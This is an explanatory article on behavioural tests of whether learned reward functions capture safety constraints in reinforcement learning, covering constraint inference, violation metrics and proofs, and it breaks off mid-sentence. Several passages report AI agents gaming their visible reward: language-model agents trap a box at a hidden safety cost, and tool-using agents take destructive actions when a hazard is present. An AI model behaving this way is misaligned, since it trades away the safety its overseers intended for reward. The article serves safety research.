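# Behavioural tests for whether learned reward functions capture intended safety constraints

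## Learned rewards, safety constraints and the basic test

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns those rewards, and engineers can write it by hand. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, so researchers infer it from what people do or which behaviour they prefer. A reward function learned this way may capture the task but miss a safety rule that the people had in mind. To check for this failure, experimenters train an agent on the learned reward and count how often it breaks the safety rule.

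Safety rules are easily left out of a reward function because people rarely state them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a designer who rewards a driving agent for short travel times. A human driver with the same instruction would still obey the traffic rules and take care around pedestrians, but an agent that optimises only travel time has no reason to do either.

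### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment moves it to a new state. On a grid, the state is the cell the agent occupies and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each state and action. The return is the total over the episode,

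$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, movement rules and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In an example grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −1, with $\gamma = 1$. A 4-step route returns 6 and an 8-step route returns 2, so a well-trained agent takes the 4-step route. However, the designers want the agent to stay out of a cell on the short route, and they consider entering it as bad as losing 20 points. Their rule is the true constraint and the cell is a penalised state. Under the true reward, the short route returns −14 and the long one still returns 2. Whether an agent with a learned reward takes the long route depends on how much of the 20-point penalty the learner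 recovered.

### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes and identified its main difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) notes the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. To choose among the candidates, Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which assumes a good but fallible demonstrator and makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $e^{G}$, where $G$ is the trajectory's total reward.

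Many safety studies assume the task reward is known and learn only the missing rule, an approach called constraint inference. Anwar and colleagues give a practical reason for this, which is that the task is usually easy to specify but the prohibitions often aren't. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds the mathematical argument that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that fixing the reward removes much of this ambiguity.

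Once the task reward is fixed, an expert's detour is evidence of a hidden constraint. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of two bridges, where a lion occupies the shorter one but the simulator contains no lion. The expert takes the longer bridge and gives up reward, so the learner can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry search the sets of states and actions that no demonstration touches for the one whose prohibition rules out the most probable trajectories. A single demonstration through a forbidden cell makes the method treat that cell as allowed, so it can miss a rule that one expert carelessly breaks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still uses this set-up, in which the learner observes rewards but not costs.

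The other main source of a learned reward is human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They then fitted a reward function $\hat r$ with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

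$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat G_1}}{e^{\hat G_1} + e^{\hat G_2}}, \qquad \hat G_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i).$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. As with Elo ratings in chess, only the difference between scores matters. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being the preferred clip, and a lead of 4 points means 98%. Developers use the same formula to fit reward models for language models, with written answers in place of clips (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Some methods also collect a separate safety signal. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), people compare behaviours and label them "safe" or "unsafe", and the agent learns from these judgements instead of true rewards and costs. Researchers call a cost function learned from such safety judgements a cost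 model.

Both kinds of data can reveal that a penalty exists and say little about its size. Suppose the two routes on the grid are the only ones. The maximum-entropy model and the Bradley-Terry model then agree on the probability that a person picks the long route when the cell carries a penalty $p$:

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{6-p}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4-p}}.$$

Suppose all ten people pick the long route. With no penalty, that outcome would be close to impossible. Its probability is about 4% with a penalty of 5, about 98% with 10, and almost exactly 100% with the true penalty of 20. So the data rule out a penalty of zero but hardly distinguish 10 from 20.

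### Constraints and penalties

A safety rule can enter the training problem as a limit or as a price. The constrained Markov decision process treats it as a limit. It adds a cost function $c$, which scores unsafe events separately from reward, and a budget $\alpha$, the largest expected total cost allowed. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \alpha .$$

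With a budget of zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never enter a state that carries a cost. The constraint is soft if the budget is positive, because the agent may then enter even a very costly state if it does so rarely enough. Suppose the forbidden cell on the grid has a cost of 1. A budget of zero forces the agent to take the long route, however much the goal is worth. If the budget is 0.5, the agent can take the short route in half of all episodes, for an average task reward of 4.

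The alternative is to subtract a penalty and train on $R - \lambda c$. The agent will then enter the cell whenever doing so saves more than $\lambda$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, object that such a coefficient sets a trade-off rate between task and safety, whereas the designer wants a particular level of safety and has to retrain with different coefficients to reach it. On the grid, the agent always takes the short route if the penalty is below 4 and never takes it if the penalty is above 4, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the policy of taking it half the time, which a budget of 0.5 allows. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove more generally that a penalty cannot always replace a constraint.

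The right coefficient also depends on the scale of the other terms. In experiments with a hand-written cost, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that a smaller cost for stepping into a hole required a larger coefficient to get similar behaviour. But large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent overly cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026). Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient during training, raising it while the agent is over budget and lowering it when the agent is under. Ramirez and colleagues favour this approach for non-negotiable requirements, though they acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data.

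A single learned reward function has no budget for total cost, so any safety rule it learns acts as a penalty, and the size of that penalty determines what the agent does. Learning a separate cost function keeps the budget, but the learned costs then have to be right in absolute terms, since the agent compares their total with that budget.

### The test, step by step

Nobody can check a learned rule against the rule real people follow if that rule is unknown. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about human drivers, and it is why their benchmark uses constraints that the experimenters themselves put in. The basic test has six steps:

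1. Plant a constraint in a simulated environment, in a place where breaking it would earn more task reward.
2. Produce data that respects it: demonstrations from an expert that knows the rule, or comparisons labelled according to it.
3. Hide the constraint from the learner.
4. Learn a reward function or a cost function from the data.
5. Train an agent on the result.
6. Count how often the agent violates the planted constraint.

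In the benchmark, the learner is given a hand-written task reward and learns only the cost. One environment is a pendulum where the reward is higher on the left side, with an added rule against going too far left. Liu and colleagues first train an expert with a Lagrangian method on the true cost, which is 1 for every violating step and 0 otherwise. They run the expert, discard every episode that contains a violation and keep the rest as demonstrations. Each constraint-inference algorithm then produces a policy from these demonstrations and the task reward.

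When a reward function is learned from comparisons, the experimenters can replace the human who makes them with a program. Christiano and colleagues did this in some of their 2017 experiments. Their program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the learner never saw that reward. They were testing whether the agent learned the task, but the same method works for a safety rule if the true reward includes a penalty for breaking it.

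A violation count needs something to compare it with. One reference point is an unconstrained agent, trained on the task reward alone. If that agent never breaks the planted rule, the test is too easy and a low count means nothing. The other is an informed agent, trained with the true constraint, which indicates what the training algorithm can achieve when it has the right rule. Experimenters also need to look at task reward, because an agent that stands still violates nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore report feasible reward, the task reward earned without breaking the constraint, next to the violation rate. (Exact definitions of both measures vary between studies.)

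The idea of a hidden safety score predates the 2022 benchmark. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid environments with a visible reward and a separate performance function that the agent never observes. In one of them, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks its path. Pushing the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, lowers the hidden score by 10 points but doesn't affect the visible reward. Both functions are hand-written, so these environments show what happens when a reward omits a rule, but they don't test whether a learner would have recovered that rule.

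Researchers still use them, now with language models as the agents. In the box environment, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports average rewards of 32.3 visible and 22.8 hidden. The gap of 9.5 is nearly the whole corner penalty, which suggests that the agents trapped the box in almost every episode. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) likewise keeps the hand-written safety score out of the agent's instructions, so the agent must discover the danger from experience.

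### Three causes of the same violation

In the two-route grid, suppose a learner has recovered the task reward correctly and put a penalty $p$ on the forbidden cell. The short route is worth $6 - p$ and the long route is worth 2. The agent takes the long route when $6 - p < 2$, so any learned penalty above 4 passes the test, although the true penalty is 20.

| Learned penalty | Short route, learned return | Long route, learned return | Route taken | Explanation |
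|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | short | rule not learned |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | short | weight too small |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | long | passes |
| 20 | −14 | 2 | long | passes |
| 20 | −14 | 2 | short | training failed |

In all three failing rows, the agent crosses the cell in every episode and earns 16 points less true reward than the best policy, a loss known as regret. The behaviour is the same but the remedies differ. A learner that missed the rule probably needs different data, an underweighted rule may only need rescaling, and a training failure requires no change to the reward. The two passing rows are just as hard to tell apart by behaviour, although a penalty of 4.5 would stop working if the detour were slightly longer.

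Underweighting is easy to overlook because a learned reward can rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one and still produce an unsafe agent. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated users who had different goals but whose preferences all heavily penalised unsafe states and actions. They prove that, with a large enough penalty and unlimited data, the learned reward ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones, and their trained reward models did so too. But when they added the learned reward, weighted by $\omega$, to a hand-written reward for a new task, weighted by $1-\omega$, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on $\omega$. In the grid, for example, the weight needed depends on the size of the learned penalty. If the learned reward is −1 on the forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere, the agent avoids the cell only when $\omega$ is above 0.8, but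 if it is −20, any $\omega$ above one sixth is enough.

Learned costs have a similar problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that the Bradley-Terry model tends to underestimate expected cost because accidents cascade. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another, so a few episodes are far worse than the rest, and a model fitted to rankings doesn't capture how much worse. Suppose nine episodes cost 0 and the tenth costs 20, with a budget of 1 per episode. The true average is 2, which is over budget. A learned cost that gives the tenth episode a 5 and the others 0 ranks them all correctly, but its average is 0.5, so the agent appears safe. Li and colleagues change the training loss to push the costs of unsafe trajectories well past the threshold.

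Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a learned reward by the agent trained on it cannot distinguish a wrong reward from a failed optimiser. A correct reward can look bad because the algorithm never found the policy it favours. A wrong reward can also look good, for example when a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, and the mistake shows only when A is unavailable.

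On a grid this small, two extra checks are enough to distinguish the failures. The first compares the learned return of the agent's route with that of the safe route. If the safe route scores higher and the agent didn't take it, as in the last row of the table, training failed. If the agent's route scores higher, the learned reward is wrong, and the second check, the value on the forbidden cell, shows whether the rule is missing or too weak. In a large environment, we may not know a good safe trajectory in advance, and a neural network has no single number that represents the rule. An informed agent trained with the same algorithm is then a useful control, because if it also breaks the rule, the learned reward may not be the cause.

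## How violations are counted

A violation rate of 4% can mean 4% of steps in one paper and 4% of episodes in another. Other papers report an average cost, or check the learned reward directly. The same agent can look safe on one of these measures and unsafe on another.

### Steps, episodes and budgets

Suppose experimenters run a finished agent for $N$ test episodes, and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps. Let $v_{i,t}$ be 1 if the agent breaks the true constraint at step $t$ of episode $i$, and 0 otherwise. The violation rate per step divides all violating steps by all steps:

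$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} v_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

Anwar and colleagues report violations per step for agents trained with constraints learned from demonstrations. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn both a task reward and a constraint from demonstrations, and explicitly define the violation rate as the number of violating steps divided by the total number of steps. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot carries an object on a tray, and every step on which the object tilts by more than 15° is a violation. Slow agents look safer by this measure because they take more steps. One violating step gives a rate of 10% on a 10-step trip and 2% on a 50-step trip.

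Liu and colleagues, who also test learned constraints, report the share of episodes with at least one violation:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_t v_{i,t} > 0\Big]$$

Here an episode with one violating step is as bad as an episode with fifty.

The third common measure is the mean cost per episode, which experimenters compare with a budget:

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t c(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \le \alpha$$

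*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels. The rewards and costs are hand-written, so the benchmark tests training algorithms and not reward learning, but the same measures apply to both. An agent counts as safe if its mean cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

A cost can also record how serious a violation is. Some costs in this benchmark are the same for every violation, such as the cost for breaking a speed limit. But in a task where a walking robot has to step around hazard zones, the cost grows with the square of how far the foot reaches into the zone, so a foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the cost of a foot at the centre.

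A budget of 25 means little without the episode length. If every violating step cost 1, it would allow violations on 12.5% of steps in the benchmark's shortest episodes (200 steps) and 1.25% in its longest (2,000 steps). Tomilin and colleagues also define the constraint with discounted costs but report undiscounted totals, which can be much larger. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of 2.5.

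The measures can rank two agents differently. Suppose each agent is tested for 100 episodes of 50 steps, with a cost of 1 per violating step. Agent A breaks the rule in 4 episodes, for a total of 60 violating steps. Agent B breaks it in 30 episodes, for one step each time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any violation | 4% | 30% |
| Violating steps | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Mean cost per episode | 0.6 | 0.3 |

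Agent A is safer if violations are counted by episode, while agent B is safer if they are counted by step or by cost. Both agents satisfy a budget of 1, even though agent A's four bad episodes have an average cost of 15 each. A soft constraint permits this, as Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, but both agents would fail a hard constraint.

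The best measure depends on how the harm arises. If the first collision does all the damage, the share of episodes with a violation seems right. If the harm builds up over time, as with exposure to a toxic substance, steps or costs are more informative.

The counts also depend on whether an episode continues after a violation. Anwar and colleagues end the episode at the first violation when they measure reward, but let it continue when they count violations. If agent A's episodes had ended at the first violation, the test would have recorded 4 violating steps instead of 60, and a mean cost of 0.04 instead of 0.6.

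### Repeated runs and recognised states

People may use a deployed system many times, so a small risk per run can become a large one. If each run causes a violation with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in $k$ runs is

$$1 - (1-q)^k .$$

For agent A, with a 4% risk per episode, the chance is 48% over 16 runs. For agent B it is 99.7%.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, report such a figure for language-model agents that carry out business tasks with software tools. The agents were trained on a specified reward, not one learned from people. The requests are harmless, but in some runs a hidden hazard makes the obvious action destructive. The harm rate covers only runs where the hazard is present, while Harm@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 runs of the same request causes harm. One agent had a harm rate of 86.3% and a Harm@16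 of 73.9%. Harm@16 is probably lower because the hazard is absent from about 90% of runs on that benchmark. Even an agent that did harm at every opportunity would reach only $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

All of these measures describe behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, also checked the learned reward itself. Their reward model, trained on labels from simulated users, classifies what happens at each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They report the share of unsafe states that the model recognises,

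$$\frac{\text{unsafe states classified as unsafe}}{\text{all unsafe states}},$$

together with the failure rate of the deployed agent, which in a navigation task is how often it crashes. In their navigation task the two measures agreed: the best model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered one.

The share of unsafe states a reward model recognises won't always match how safely an agent trained on it behaves. A model that recognises 99% of unsafe states can still produce an unsafe agent if the most rewarding route passes through the remaining 1%. An agent can also be safe when the model misses most unsafe states, as long as every shortcut passes through one it recognises. A model that labels every state unsafe gets a perfect recognition score because it misses none of the unsafe ones.

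The model can correctly classify a state as unsafe and still predict a positive reward for it, because the predicted reward in this method is an average over the three classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good state is worth 10 and an unsafe one −5, and the model gives an unsafe state a 60% probability of being unsafe and a 40% probability of being good. The predicted reward is then $0.6 \times (-5) + 0.4 \times 10 = 1$, which gives an agent trained on it a reason to enter that state.

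### Why safety needs a second measure

Some training methods produce agents that stay safe by accomplishing almost nothing. In the hardest version of one task from Tomilin and colleagues, a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the floor. Five of the seven safety methods would count as successful on cost alone, because their agents had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the budget of 25. But those agents earned rewards of at most 0.1, compared with 15.6 for the unconstrained agent, which had a cost of 135.9.

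Learned constraints can cause the same problem by forbidding too much. When Anwar and colleagues moved learned constraints to new robots, two of the comparison methods had no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint.

Feasible reward exposes such agents, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Liu and colleagues define it in one place as the reward collected before any violation, and elsewhere as the reward from trajectories without violations. Anwar and colleagues stop the episode at the first violation, which matches the first definition. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use the second, which doesn't specify whether a violating episode counts as zero or is excluded from the average.

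The differences can be large. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in 50-step episodes, and in half of them it breaks the rule after collecting 40 points.

| Calculation | Feasible reward |
|---|---|
| Reward up to the first violation | 45 |
| Violating episodes count as zero | 25 |
| Violating episodes left out | 50 |

The last calculation gives this agent the same score as one that never breaks the rule, so it is useful only alongside a violation rate.

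For tasks with a clear goal, Jang and colleagues separate goal completion, which means reaching the goal with or without violations, from task success, which means reaching it without any. If the agent in the example always reaches its goal, it has 100% completion and 50% success. Reporting both helps distinguish an agent that can't do the task, which has low completion, from an unsafe one, which has high completion but low success.

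A combined verdict can depend on a very small difference in cost. In the easiest version of a navigation task from Tomilin and colleagues, one method earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and counts as unsafe, while another earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and counts as safe. Results this close are to be expected because many of these algorithms adjust the agent until its cost is near the budget, and random variation then determines whether it ends up over or under.

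Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, use a stricter criterion for industrial planning problems with hand-written costs. An agent must earn a reward within 35% of the optimum and keep its cost below 25. To compare methods that trade reward for safety, they also rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$S_w = w \tilde R - (1-w) \tilde C$$

for 101 values of the weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where $\tilde R$ is the rescaled reward and $\tilde C$ the rescaled cost. The method that comes first for the widest range of weights wins. This avoids a single arbitrary trade-off, but the rescaling can shrink a large difference in violations and so favour high-reward methods, as they acknowledge.

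### Reference agents

A violation rate of 10% is a good result if the unconstrained agent breaks the rule 95% of the time, but it is little evidence of improvement if that agent breaks the rule only 12% of the time.

Even a carefully built benchmark can include constraints that an unconstrained agent meets. Tomilin and colleagues found that unconstrained agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, met the budget of 25 on the easiest level of two tasks, with mean costs of 15.0 and 20.2. Meeting the budget on those levels is therefore not evidence that a method handles constraints. The result also depends on the algorithm, as unconstrained agents trained with SAC exceeded the budget on the second task. Testing one unconstrained agent is therefore not quite enough to show that a constraint is irrelevant.

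Testing the informed agent helps avoid the opposite mistake, choosing a constraint that no agent could satisfy. Liu and colleagues rejected several candidate constraints for this reason when they built a driving environment from recordings of German motorways. With speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, the car started above the limit in many scenarios, so every agent violated it. With minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres to other cars, even the informed agent drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance.

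The planted rule sets a speed limit of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres. At the average speed in the recordings, about 30 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in two thirds of a second, while the usual advice is to leave a gap of two seconds. The rule is testable, but it is much weaker than the one a careful driver would follow.

An informed agent isn't an upper limit on performance either. It has the right constraint but may still have been trained badly, and Liu and colleagues found that agents with learned constraints did better in some of the easier environments. For problems that an exact solver can handle, Ramanujam and colleagues compute the best reward achievable with every constraint enforced. This is a firmer reference point because it distinguishes a hard problem from a weak training algorithm.

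### Sampling error and rare events

An agent with no violations in 100 test episodes may still be unsafe. If its true violation rate per episode is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If a test of 100 episodes records no violations, the upper 95% confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3%. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing such a test without a violation. Liu and colleagues report violation rates of zero for some methods. They list 100 runs in their main results but 50 in their appendix, and with 50 runs the bound is nearly 6%.

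Nonzero counts are imprecise too. Agent A's 4 violating episodes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. Its 5,000 steps are not 5,000 independent observations, because the violating steps were all clustered in those four episodes.

More episodes also don't help with variation between training runs. Training involves chance, so the same method with the same learned reward can produce a safe agent once and an unsafe one the next time. Tomilin and colleagues measured this by training each method 20 times on the easiest level of every task. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two training runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed so well that the interval was narrower than with all 20, so a study with three runs can look precise by luck.

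Rare, severe events can take an impractical number of episodes to test for. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without an accident. Measuring the average cost per episode has the same problem. Suppose one episode in 1,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 1,000, and all other episodes have zero cost. The true mean cost is 1 per episode, but about 90% of 100-episode tests would contain no accident and report a mean of 0. If the limit were 0.5, this agent would usually pass even though its true mean cost is twice the limit.

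One remedy is to put the hazard into every test episode, as Dong and colleagues' conditional harm rate does in effect. If a hazard occurs in 10% of real episodes, 100 ordinary tests contain about ten hazards. If none of those ten results in harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is still 26% of hazardous episodes. If the hazard is present in all 100 tests and none results in harm, the bound falls to 3% of hazardous episodes, or 0.3% of all episodes. But this works only for hazards the experimenters thought of, and the accuracy of the overall figure depends on their estimate of how often the hazard occurs.

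### Violations during training

An agent may break a rule many times while it learns and never afterwards. In a simulator this usually does no harm, but for a robot that learns in the real world the violations during training are real accidents. Tomilin and colleagues measure how far the agent exceeds its budget over the whole of training. If $C(t)$ is its mean cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the cumulative violation is

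$$\frac{1}{\alpha (T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - \alpha,\, 0\big)\, dt .$$

A value of 0.5 means that the agent exceeded its budget by 50% on average. In a task where a humanoid robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four safety methods measured this way met the budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it during training, one by more than 100% on average. The fourth never exceeded it but barely learned to run.

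This measure can mislead because it counts only the cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 24 per episode throughout training has a cumulative violation of 0. An agent with a cost of 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 0 afterwards has a cumulative violation of 0.2, although its average cost is only 7.5. If each unit of cost is a real injury, the second agent caused far fewer injuries.

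Training costs are also a poor substitute for a test of the finished agent, because agents explore during training by trying actions other than the one currently estimated to be best. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues reported training and testing separately, and turned off both learning and exploration during testing. Ramanujam and colleagues compared the last round of training with the evaluation that followed, and flagged cases where the results differed by more than 100 points and more than 30%. Several methods had cost gaps that large, even in environments with no randomness.

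When the reward is learned, violations can occur even earlier, while researchers collect the data. Reddy and colleagues reduce this risk by asking users to label imagined trajectories, generated by a learned model of the environment, so users can label crashes without anyone crashing a real vehicle. Learning this model still requires some real experience. Reddy and colleagues used random actions for simplicity, but suggest that safe demonstrations could replace them.

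## What can be proved about learned rewards and violations

Unlike a behavioural test, which covers one environment and one trained agent, a proof can cover a whole class of environments. It can also show that some failures would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect training algorithm.

### Several rules fit the same demonstrations

An expert who takes the long route on the example grid may be avoiding a forbidden cell, or may like something there, such as a view worth 5 points. Most of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey assume that the task reward is known. This assumption rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't determine which constraint the expert was obeying.

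The short route takes four steps, so it passes through three cells between the start and the goal. Seven possible constraints would explain the detour, because the expert could be forbidden from entering any one of these cells, any two or all three. Researchers usually look for the smallest constraint that explains the data. Without that preference, a learner could forbid everything the expert didn't do. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this would keep the agent safe but make it perform badly on new tasks. On the grid, preferring the smallest constraint leaves three candidates, one for each cell, and the demonstration gives no reason to choose one over another.

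All seven candidates pass the basic test. Suppose the true constraint forbids the middle cell and the learner forbids the first one. The trained agent still takes the long route and never violates the true constraint. The mistake would matter only if the agent started elsewhere and joined the short route at its second cell. Demonstrations from several starting points help narrow down the candidates.

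Constraints can also make it harder to identify the reward. Without constraints, and under suitable assumptions about the expert, researchers can identify a reward function up to potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and never changes which policies are best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this result may fail when there are safety constraints. For example, if a treasure lies inside a forbidden area, an expert who obeys the constraint never goes in, so the demonstrations look the same whether the treasure is worth 1 point or 100.

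### States where failure is inevitable

A car is 20 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a crash is already unavoidable. A careful driver never gets into this position, so safe demonstrations contain no crashes and no states that inevitably lead to one.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the failure set, the states where the agent has already failed, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it can no longer avoid failing. They prove that an expert who avoids the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube, so safe demonstrations alone cannot show which of the two the expert was avoiding. They also prove that an idealised constraint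 learner recovers the tube if it has a perfect optimiser and the expert is random enough to visit every state outside the tube. Neither condition holds in practice, but in simulations of a car-like robot steering around an obstacle, the learned constraint came close to the tube that they had calculated separately.

In the environment where the data came from, this error is harmless, since the agent could not have used the extra forbidden states safely. But the tube depends on the vehicle. With brakes half as strong, the same car needs 50 metres to stop, and a constraint learned from its driver would forbid being closer than 50 metres at that speed. If engineers then use this constraint for the car with better brakes, the agent keeps twice the distance it needs. It has no violations, so the problem would show only in its lower task reward. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint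 from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of those constraints forbid.

### Rewards cannot enforce every budget

On the example grid, no fixed penalty could reliably replace a budget of 0.5. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in some problems with a budget, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy.

A simplified version of their example has one state and one decision per episode. Action A earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while action B has neither reward nor cost. The budget is 0.5, so the best safe policy is to choose A half the time. A learner looks for a reward function that makes this mixture optimal. If the function valued one action more than the other, the best policy would be to choose that action every time, so the two actions must have equal value. But then every policy is optimal, including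 the one that always chooses A and has a cost of twice the budget.

Always choosing B is also optimal here, and it is safe, so an agent could pass by luck. The original example rules this out by giving B a second cost with its own budget of one half, so that only the even mixture is safe. Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises, so any reward that fits the expert also has an optimal policy that exceeds one of the budgets.

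Not every trained agent will be unsafe. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly, and an agent with this bonus would choose two tied actions equally often. However, the bonus must then be used every time an agent is trained on the learned reward. Suppose the budget is 0.7, so that the expert chooses A 70% of the time. A maximum-entropy learner then assigns A a reward that is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than B's. An agent trained on that reward without the bonus always chooses A, so its cost is 1, which is over the budget.

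The argument also requires a soft constraint. With a budget of zero, the expert always chooses B, and any reward that favours B reproduces this behaviour.

In a second proposition, Lindner and colleagues prove that when several tasks share a safety rule, there may be no single penalty that can be learned from them and added to the reward of any new task, even if the learner knows every task's reward. Suppose A is worth 1 in the first task and 3 in the second, with the same budget of 0.5. Both experts choose A half the time, so a shared penalty on A would have to equal 1 to produce a tie in the first task and 3 in the second. If the penalty is 1, the agent always chooses A in the second task and exceeds the budget. If it is 3, the agent never chooses A in the first task and gives up the 0.5 points it could have earned safely.

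### What safe demonstrations do guarantee

Lindner and colleagues avoid learning a reward altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a mixture of safe policies is safe. If two demonstrators have expected costs $J(\pi_1)$ and $J(\pi_2)$ within the budget $\alpha$, then an agent that copies the first with probability $w$ and the second otherwise has an expected cost of

$$w\,J(\pi_1) + (1-w)\,J(\pi_2) \le \alpha .$$

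The same holds for any number of demonstrators and any number of constraints. The method describes each demonstrator by the expected totals of certain features, such as speed or distance from other cars. It then allows any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Every such policy is provably safe if all the demonstrators are safe and the true cost is a weighted sum of the features. This guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the demonstrators' goals or on how well they achieve them.

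The resulting safe set can be surprisingly restrictive. In the one-decision example, suppose one demonstrator chooses A 20% of the time and another 50%. The method then allows only policies that choose A between 20% and 50% of the time. It excludes never choosing A, even though that is safe, because the demonstrations don't show which action has the cost. If B had the cost instead, choosing B every time might break the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method could guarantee a larger safe set from the same demonstrations without further assumptions.

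Guaranteeing good performance takes more. The proof for perfect experts requires that each one is optimal for its own task, that rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The agent's loss compared with the best safe policy then goes to zero as the number of experts grows. How many are enough depends on the number of corners, $N$, of the true safe set, which is a many-sided shape in the space of feature totals. For a probability of at most $\delta$ that any reward is lost, the bound is

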